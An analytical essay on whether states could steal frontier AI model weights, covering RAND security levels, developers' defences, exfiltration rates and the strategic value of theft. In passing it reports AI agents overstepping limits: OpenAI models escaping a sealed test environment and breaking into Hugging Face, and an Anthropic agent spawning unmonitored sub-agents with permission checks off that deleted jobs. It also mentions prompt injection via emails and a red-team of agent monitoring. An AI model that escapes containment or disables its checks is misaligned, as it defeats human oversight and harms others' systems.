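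Attackers have the advantage once they are inside a network, because an AI agent may finish its work before anyone reads the alert. The FBI now advises organisations to cut off stolen logins and infected machines automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards. Automatic cutoffs will sometimes lock out innocent employees. The FBI also warns that attackers can get in through an organisation's own AI tools by hiding instructions for them in an email or invoice.

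Hackers face similar risks from their own tools. People downloaded a backdoored copy of Artex about 9,000 times, so some of the attackers may have been hacked themselves.

It is too early to tell whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI. Large companies with their own security teams can probably keep up better than small ones, which may not have anyone available to fix a flaw the day it becomes known.

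### More targets at once

AI developers depend on many such small companies. A state's hackers once had to decide whether a data-labelling firm or a building contractor was worth weeks of a skilled team's time. With agents, they can try all of a developer's suppliers and competitors at once, then concentrate on whichever network they get into. The FBI warns that Artex is especially good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals, and that agents can map which organisations trust one another.

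*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google found attackers targeting proprietary AI technology and stealing access to paid AI services. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes an automated campaign that searched more than 400 organisations for logins to code repositories, cloud accounts and AI services. Nobody has publicly linked that campaign to a state, but a spy could use the same logins to reach a developer's code.

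The Russian group that Anthropic investigated has used agents to steal AI-related technology. It took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. None of the Chinese or North Korean campaigns described here is publicly known to have reached a frontier developer, though Anthropic did not name the technology companies that GTG-1002 attacked.

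## Could a state steal a leading model's weights today?

A capable state could probably steal a leading model's weights today if it made the theft a priority. No such theft is publicly known, but Anthropic admits that its defences are not designed to stop the best state hackers, and security reviewers reportedly rate OpenAI's defences similarly. China is the more likely thief. North Korea has fewer resources, but its supply-chain attack on the exchange Bybit was as careful as many operations by richer states.

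### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

Most of the debate uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each one.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
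| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets don't include what the attacker already has. A state agency can also tap communications networks, send people to break into buildings, and protect its hackers from arrest.

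RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting known software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and judged how feasible each was for each class of attacker. A developer has to defend against all of them, so one with excellent network security still falls short of Security Level 4 (SL4) if a state could bribe an engineer to steal the weights.

For SL3, a developer should keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and let few people read them. It should also harden the software through which everyone else uses the model, look for insider threats and hire outsiders to attack its defences. SL4 requires stricter isolation, better physical security and closer checks on suppliers. It also relies on confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the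 weights.

SL5 requires measures that developers can't yet buy. RAND's list includes completely isolated networks for research and training, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that would run a model without releasing its weights. Even for a system that meets SL5, RAND said only that it could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations.

No organisation certifies these levels. RAND offered them as benchmarks, and two competent reviewers could reasonably give the same company different scores.

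### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Security at that level should keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report.

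Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating was too low, because an outsider can't see either the defences a company keeps quiet about or the flaws in them.

Anthropic's own documents support the main finding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the protections that it calls ASL-3 and applies to its stronger models. They are meant to stop most attackers but exclude three kinds:

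- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks out of zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone with lasting access to the systems that process weights, or anyone who can request temporary access

RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so the last exclusion puts Anthropic's stated goal short of SL3 on that point. A rating of "just below" SL3 is about what a reader of the company's own report would expect.

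The next report, in August, excluded states with new zero-day attacks and sophisticated insiders, according to a security blogger's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Anthropic knows its own weaknesses, but it can't inspect Google's or OpenAI's security, and it has an obvious interest in believing that its rivals are no better.

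Google may well be better protected in some respects. It designs its own AI chips, owns many of its data centres and has been defending itself against Chinese state hackers since 2009. But Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for a year before anyone there noticed, and the reported ratings don't cover the company.

Anthropic gave three plausible reasons why defence is getting harder. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences. And as developers make distillation and anonymous access more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

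The exclusion of attackers with zero-days also matters more than it used to. By July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. If models can find such flaws, well over ten groups can probably use them now or will be able to soon.

Some of the most valuable weights may belong to models that the public never sees. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, a model stronger than its public ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Foreign companies can't query Model 2 to distil it, so anyone who wants it has to break in or recruit an insider. But an unreleased model can stay on fewer machines. Anthropic serves its public models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and each of those companies employs people who can reach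 the hardware.

### What Anthropic's controls would stop

Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights. A second employee has to approve requests for access. Staff computers run only approved software, logins require a physical security key, and the most powerful cloud accounts expire after an hour. Systems also reject requests from outside approved network locations, even with the correct password.

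These controls would have made several known thefts harder. For example, the Brickstorm hackers used the employee's password, which would be of little use on its own against a system that also checks the device and location. But a state with a zero-day could take over an approved device in an approved location and wait for its owner to log in. It might also get around a control that has exceptions. According to ai.rud.is, the August report blacked out caveats to six of the ten controls without identifying the six. Publishing the caveats would help an attacker, but without them outsiders can't tell how strong the controls are.

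One incident in the August report suggests where the gaps might be. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared. A spy's agent that only copied files would not have been noticed this way. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake and has since added controls that would very likely prevent a repeat.

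Few outsiders have tested any of this with inside access. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. A reviewer with full access could settle much of the argument about RAND's ratings, even if the company published only the score.

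### What the companies have promised

The leading developers all publish policies on dangerous models, and these include promises about security. Companies revise these policies often. The versions compared here are Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, and Anthropic's ASL-3 as described in February 2026.

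| Developer | Promise | Does it cover capable states? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong protection against most attackers | No, if they specifically target Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | Only at SL4, for models that could automate AI research |
| OpenAI | A list of controls for models with "High" capabilities | It names no class of attacker |
| Meta | Limits on access and protection against hacking | It names no class of attacker |
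| xAI | Security good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker | No |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to check because it uses RAND's security levels. It recommends only SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons, two levels below what RAND thinks is needed to stop a routine state operation. Google DeepMind also argues that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it, because a thief can target the developer with the weakest security.

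Meta's promise is the loosest. It would prevent theft of its most dangerous category of model only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which lets the company decide how much security is too expensive. None of the five companies promises SL5.

### Slowing the copy down

Weights are large files, so a developer can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that store them. Frontier developers don't publish the sizes of their models, though Anthropic describes weights as "multi-terabyte".

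A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, would fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it would take about 2.2 hours, so a thief could start in the evening and finish the same night. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about nine days, giving defenders more than a week to notice a steady flow of data to an unfamiliar address. If they stopped the transfer halfway, the half already copied would be close to useless.

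A thief can shrink the file before copying it. Rounding each weight from eight bits to four halves the copying time and usually reduces the model's quality only slightly.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | 1 terabyte | Shrunk to half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
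| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

A thief gains more by copying slowly than by compressing the weights. The Brickstorm hackers went undiscovered for an average of 393 days. In that time, a connection of about 0.24 megabits per second would carry the whole terabyte, and a flow that small is easy to miss in a large company's traffic. But after a year of copying, the thief would have a year-old model, probably well behind the newest one.

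Hackers have copied terabytes out of poorly defended networks before. If Andariel took 30 days to copy the 3 terabytes it allegedly stole from the Oregon defence contractor, it averaged only about 9 megabits per second.

The limits are also harder to apply to machines that answer customers, because they have to send data out all day. Suppose a service writes 100 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each. That is 400 gigabytes of text, so in two and a half days the company sends out as much data as the weights file contains. An intruder might hide pieces of the model in that traffic. Research computers need to send out far less, and in 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

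None of this stops someone with physical access, who could carry out a terabyte on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Stopping that person requires encryption, guards and locked ports.

### Why SL5 is hard

A developer can't easily check its own hardware. Most of its chips are made in Taiwan, other companies assemble the servers in several countries, and a large data centre may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. A state could tamper with a part before it arrives. Confidential computing reduces the number of parts a developer has to trust, but it isn't yet reliable against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that equipment costing under $1,000 could extract secret keys from computers protected this way.

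Using a model on an isolated network is easier than developing one there. Government users already run special versions of Claude on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, where each user needs a security clearance and an approved network. But researchers who train models constantly download open-source code and new data, and a company that sells a model to the public has to connect some copy of it to the internet. It could keep its newest model isolated and sell an older one, but it would lose revenue to competitors that sold their newest. Isolated networks can also be breached. The Stuxnet software, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, reached Iranian uranium centrifuges that were not connected to the internet.

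Vetting staff is slow and imperfect. An American top-secret clearance often takes more than half a year and is normally open only to citizens, while many of the best AI researchers are foreign. A clearance also doesn't rule out theft, since Edward Snowden had one when he copied the NSA's files. Vetting works better when very few people need access, so reducing that number is probably the easier first step.

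The strictest measures would also slow research down. Engineers will try fewer ideas if they need a colleague's approval every time they look at a model, or if their AI agents can't reach the internet. A frontier developer that believes it is only months ahead of its rivals will mind this delay more than the cost of guards.

### What stronger security might cost

RAND warned in 2024 that some of the measures needed for Security Level 5 (SL5), its standard for defending against the strongest attackers, could take about five years to develop. Even if work had started immediately, they might not be ready until 2029. There seems to be no detailed public estimate of what SL5 would cost.

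Anthropic's work in the spring of 2026 gives a rough idea of the effort that much smaller improvements require. From early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, transferred some researchers too, and paused most new product features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most teams had met their targets by early summer. The changes included cutting the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

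If each of those engineers costs $500,000 a year, which is a plausible guess, three months of their work comes to about $19 million. That is a small sum for Anthropic. The pause in new features probably cost it more, because competitors kept releasing theirs. Even after this effort, Anthropic put capable states out of scope in August.

Whether stronger security is worth the money depends largely on who would suffer from a theft. Suppose better security cost $1 billion a year and reduced the yearly chance of a theft by ten percentage points. It would be worth buying if a theft did more than $10 billion of harm. But a company counts mainly its own losses, and it might not lose any customers if a foreign army quietly used its stolen model. If the company expected a theft to cost it $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, it would rationally refuse to pay for security that the public badly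 needed.

Sceptics can reply that the harm may be smaller than this, because similar models soon become available anyway. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a freely available model, is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though this is a passing opinion unsupported by any test. If that were right, a state would have little reason to risk stealing Mythos 5. The argument is weaker for a model like Model 2, which is more capable than anything a thief could download. Basic defences are worth paying for even if the sceptics are right, because they also protect customers' data and algorithmic secrets.

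### Companies, governments or both?

Companies could do more on their own. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that developers' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about the risks of their models, and that governments should require them to do more. Anthropic's spring programme supports her first point, because a few months of effort produced improvements that the company could have made earlier.

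RAND concluded that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic repeated that conclusion in February 2026, when it loosened its own safety policy. The reasoning is sound, and although a company benefits from saying that the hardest part is someone else's job, RAND had no such interest. Only a government can tell a developer what intercepted messages reveal about a planned theft, or investigate employees as thoroughly as it does its own officials. Reaching SL4 does not seem to require waiting for that help.

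Requiring security by law also has problems. A law can list required controls, which go out of date, or it can name the attackers a company must be able to stop, which is hard to verify. Anthropic listed controls in earlier versions of its own policy and dropped them as "overly rigid". A law based on attackers would need inspectors with real access, and spies would target them too. Governments also lose secrets, including the NSA's hacking tools. Companies might also reasonably worry that strict rules would drive away foreign researchers or give officials control over what the companies publish.

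Another dispute is over which companies to regulate. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that rules on advanced AI should apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those limits would exempt small companies, including any that had a model worth stealing. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's capabilities may make sense later.

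Existing laws mostly require less than SL4. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it sets no minimum level of security. The EU requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful models and gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. Its voluntary code asks each developer to name the attackers it plans to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Meta refused to sign the code. In the United States, the defence law passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI suppliers, which gives the government influence only over those suppliers.

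Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so, like F5, it must now normally disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. If Anthropic detected the theft of a leading model, the theft would almost certainly qualify.

Developers have begun to guard their offices as well as their networks against spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, which summarises another *Financial Times* story. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for insider threats. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works. These measures probably protect algorithmic secrets, which people discuss in meetings, more than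 weights, which are stored in data centres elsewhere. They could still help against an employee recruited by a foreign state, whom better software alone is unlikely to stop.

The encryption that protects weights may need replacing as well. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and four other companies urged everyone to move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. States already collect encrypted data hoping to decrypt it later, though a model would lose much of its value while they waited. The discoveries give foreign spies another reason to break into the companies that made them.

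## What would a stolen model be worth to China or North Korea?

A stolen frontier model could help China a great deal for some months, especially if its developer had never released it, but a single theft would not give China a lasting lead. North Korea could run a stolen model too, and would probably use it for hacking and job fraud. In the long run, unpublished training methods are likely to be worth more to China than model weights, but they would probably be much less useful to North Korea.

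### Why a theft could matter a great deal

A state that steals a model avoids the cost of training it. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, expected training runs to soon cost more than the Stuxnet attack on Iran, which reportedly cost around $1 billion (Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*). At those prices, a state could spend heavily on a theft and still save money. China would care more about saving chips than money, because training a frontier model ties up tens of thousands of them.

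A thief can also train the safeguards out of a stolen model. Hackers already have Chinese models with weak safeguards, so a stolen model would help them only to the extent that it is more capable.

That difference is greatest for models that developers keep internal, such as Anthropic's Model 2. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee imagines an internal OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could use it to build its own next model, and might overtake OpenAI. Without needing fraudulent accounts, the thief could also read the model's hidden reasoning, collect as many answers as it liked, and train a smaller model that runs on weaker chips.

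Banerjee is more doubtful about other uses. A thief who sold public access would have to compete on price with the original developer, which has more chips. The developer could also have trained the model to respond to a secret phrase, and could type it in to check whether the thief's product was a copy. Weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it, unless the training data included the company's internal documents.

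### The cryptographic discoveries

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these discoveries prompted the NSA's warning three days earlier. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for encryption that resists quantum computers. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

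Anthropic was much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic's secrecy in December suggests that the newer findings would be worth much more to a spy.

A spy could try to steal the findings, the methods that led to them, or the models. The findings may be the easiest to carry, since a mathematical weakness might fit in a few pages of notes. An intelligence service with its own mathematicians would not need the model that found it. But the findings will lose value as organisations change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations will stay exposed for longer. A model that can find such weaknesses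 might still be useful after that, because it might find others.

China may not need to steal this knowledge. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so anyone with a good enough model or enough talented mathematicians could discover them. The two companies point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research.

### Why one theft would not settle the race

American developers lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026. If so, even a thief who copied the newest model instantly would be less than a year ahead of Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. A thief who took a year to copy it could end up with a model worse than the free ones. Unreleased models may be further ahead, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

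The advantage would also fade. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when both have equally capable AI. If a Chinese lab stole the best American model and nothing else, it would make 12 ÷ 1.9 = 6.3 months' worth of progress at the American pace over the next 12 months. It would end the year 5.7 months behind, which is almost the gap that Wang describes today.

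This calculation is rough. It may overstate the value of the theft, because it assumes that the Chinese lab can build on the stolen model as easily as the people who made it. It may also understate the value, because hackers who stay inside a network, as the users of Brickstorm did, could take the next model as well.

### How short of chips is China?

The estimates vary because they measure different things. Parrack and Wang compare the two countries' total computing power for AI. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compare what the leading American and Chinese chip designers will produce this year. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, uses satellite images of cooling equipment to compare one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner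 Mongolia, with the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

| What is compared | American advantage | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing power | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Total AI computing power | 7 to 1 | Freedom Frequency |
| Computing power of chips made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |

The gap in new chips is probably wider than the gap in total computing power because China also has Nvidia chips and chips from other Chinese makers. The data centre comparison is the least certain. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but their range is 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has since raised its estimate for the American site to about 1,475,000, which makes the ratio about 18 to 1.

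Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Part of the problem is memory, which the chips need to hold a stolen model's weights. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

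Washington could ease the shortage by selling China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so such a sale would provide about 37 times Horinger's computing power.

### What one server can do

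A 1-terabyte model just fits in one server with eight H200 chips. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128, which leaves 128 for the conversations in progress. If a long conversation takes up 4 gigabytes, the server can handle 32 at once.

To add one token to each conversation, the chips have to read through the weights. Each chip reads about 4.8 terabytes a second, so the eight together can read the whole model about 38 times a second. With 32 conversations running at once, the ceiling is 38 × 32, or about 1,200 tokens a second. (Many models use only part of their weights for each token, which makes them faster.) If the thieves reached half the ceiling, they would have 32 AI agents working day and night and writing about 50 million tokens a day in total. At $3 per chip per hour, a plausible rental price, the server would cost about $210,000 a year, which even a contractor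 like i-Soon could have afforded.

A public service would need far more chips. Giving 20 million people 5,000 tokens each per day would take 100 billion tokens a day, or about 2,000 such servers with 16,000 chips in total, and more at busy hours. A research fleet of 100,000 agents would need about 25,000 chips, plus the chips for their experiments.

China could find 16,000 chips, about a fifth of those at Horinger, so the chip shortage doesn't stop it from using a stolen model widely. Huawei's chips would be less convenient, because eight of its 910C chips, with 128 gigabytes each, would have almost no memory left for conversations after loading the model. But most of the 16,000 chips are presumably already in use, so the stolen model would mainly replace Chinese models rather than add to them, and China would gain only the difference in quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the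 Gap* (2025) similarly argued that America's advantage in total computing power mattered more than whose model scored best. It also predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, which looks premature if Wang is right about the gap in late 2026.

### Weights or methods?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving of computing needs every eight months. If better methods alone account for this, a developer who is t months ahead in methods gets 2^(t/8) times as much from each chip, or 1.7 to 2.2 times as much with a lead of six to nine months. By this rough calculation, stealing all the methods behind the American lead would help China's training about as much as doubling its AI chips.

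That estimate is probably too high, because Chinese developers can read published methods and have good ideas of their own. The theft would also leave the Americans with their advantage in chips. Still, China could copy a document in minutes, whereas it would need years to double its number of chips.

Brundage ranks weights above methods. He argues that methods are valuable only because they help someone build better weights or use them better, and that what matters in the end is who has the most capable model. He also thinks that methods are too easy to remember and repeat for companies to protect many of them. This second argument is about what can be defended, not what a thief should want, so a developer could sensibly spend most of its security budget on weights even if its methods were worth more to Beijing.

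For China, then, the methods are probably worth more than the weights, except perhaps when the weights belong to an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. A thief may get both. Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the methods already.

### What North Korea would gain

North Korea can't train a frontier model or serve one to millions of people, but it could run one. A server with eight H200s costs a few hundred thousand dollars, a small fraction of what its hackers steal. US export rules forbid selling such a server to North Korea, but its IT workers are experienced at renting and buying things under other people's names.

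Thirty-two agents would be enough to write convincing messages to programmers, look for flaws in an exchange's software and sort the email that Kimsuky steals. For fake job applications, a stolen model would probably not be much better than DeepSeek's free ones. It could make more difference in finding new software flaws, where a slightly better model might succeed once and earn hundreds of millions of dollars.

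Selling the weights would be less attractive. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay over $100 million for them, but doubts they are worth that much when free models are nearly as capable. Even that price would be under 2 percent of what the thieves took from Binance, and a frontier developer could be harder to break into than an exchange.

North Korea could do little with secrets about training a model from scratch, but it could use a few techniques for improving a finished model, or for getting better answers from it, on one server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such techniques are fairly cheap to apply and work on models that anyone can download.

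North Korea might want the cryptographic findings more than any model. If one of the weaknesses affects the digital signatures that authorise cryptocurrency transfers, a thief might be able to move money without tricking anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether those signatures are affected.

### Does theft take away the time to be careful?

A developer with a seven-month lead can test a model for three months and still be first. If a rival steals the model, the developer may lose its lead during those three months. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party and have limited time to ensure that they do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, but Parrack,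 who argues that developers should slow down, takes a similar view of theft.

Parrack argues that the United States can safely slow its research because its main advantage is in chips, which hackers can't copy. Slower research would also give companies time to improve their security. This argument is persuasive for a single theft, because the United States would soon pull ahead again. It is less persuasive if export controls fail, or if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a few months decide the outcome.

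Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool, not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). If that is right, a stolen model is less likely to prompt China to race for far more powerful AI. But policymakers' goals can change, and a stolen model might help change them if it made such a race look feasible.

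Competition among American developers may also use up the lead, even without espionage. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If that is right, a developer that slowed down for safety would have to worry about its American rivals before foreign ones.

Theft is also dangerous even if nobody races, because a thief who took an unsafe model would run it without the developer's monitoring or, perhaps, its records of what had gone wrong. OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later cancelled a release over safety concerns.

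### Could spying and sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think mutual vulnerability could prevent a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state watches its rivals' projects and sabotages any aggressive bid for dominance, secretly at first, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state makes such a bid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that this threat slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

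Espionage would then do some good, because a state that can see its rival's progress has less reason to panic. A reader who defended the idea in a comment on a critical article went further and called the theft of weights itself a kind of "maiming", since it narrows the gap between states. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, had also argued that if China can steal a superintelligent model, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate China, which would then have less reason to attack.

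Their main objection is that AI lacks the clear trigger that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Sabotage may fail, or only delay a project until its owner rebuilds. A threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

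The reader who defended MAIM suggested drawing a clearer line at setting thousands of AIs to do AI research without people. That would probably take months to produce superintelligence, and rivals could notice it and interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply more generally that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on measures that make the threats predictable. They may be right about the motive. But MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop superintelligence from being built, points out in *Refining MAIM* that such a regime depends on states being able to spot dangerous progress and stop it in time. Access to a company's email doesn't necessarily let an intruder do either.

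The proposal also conflicts with good security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that projects would need security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted instead wanted to deter theft and sabotage altogether.

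MAIM would need security at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which is about where reviewers reportedly place OpenAI and Anthropic now. But if Chinese spies can watch a network, they can also copy the weights from it. North Korea's best hackers might get in too, and the threat of sabotage would do little to deter North Korea, because it has no frontier project to lose.
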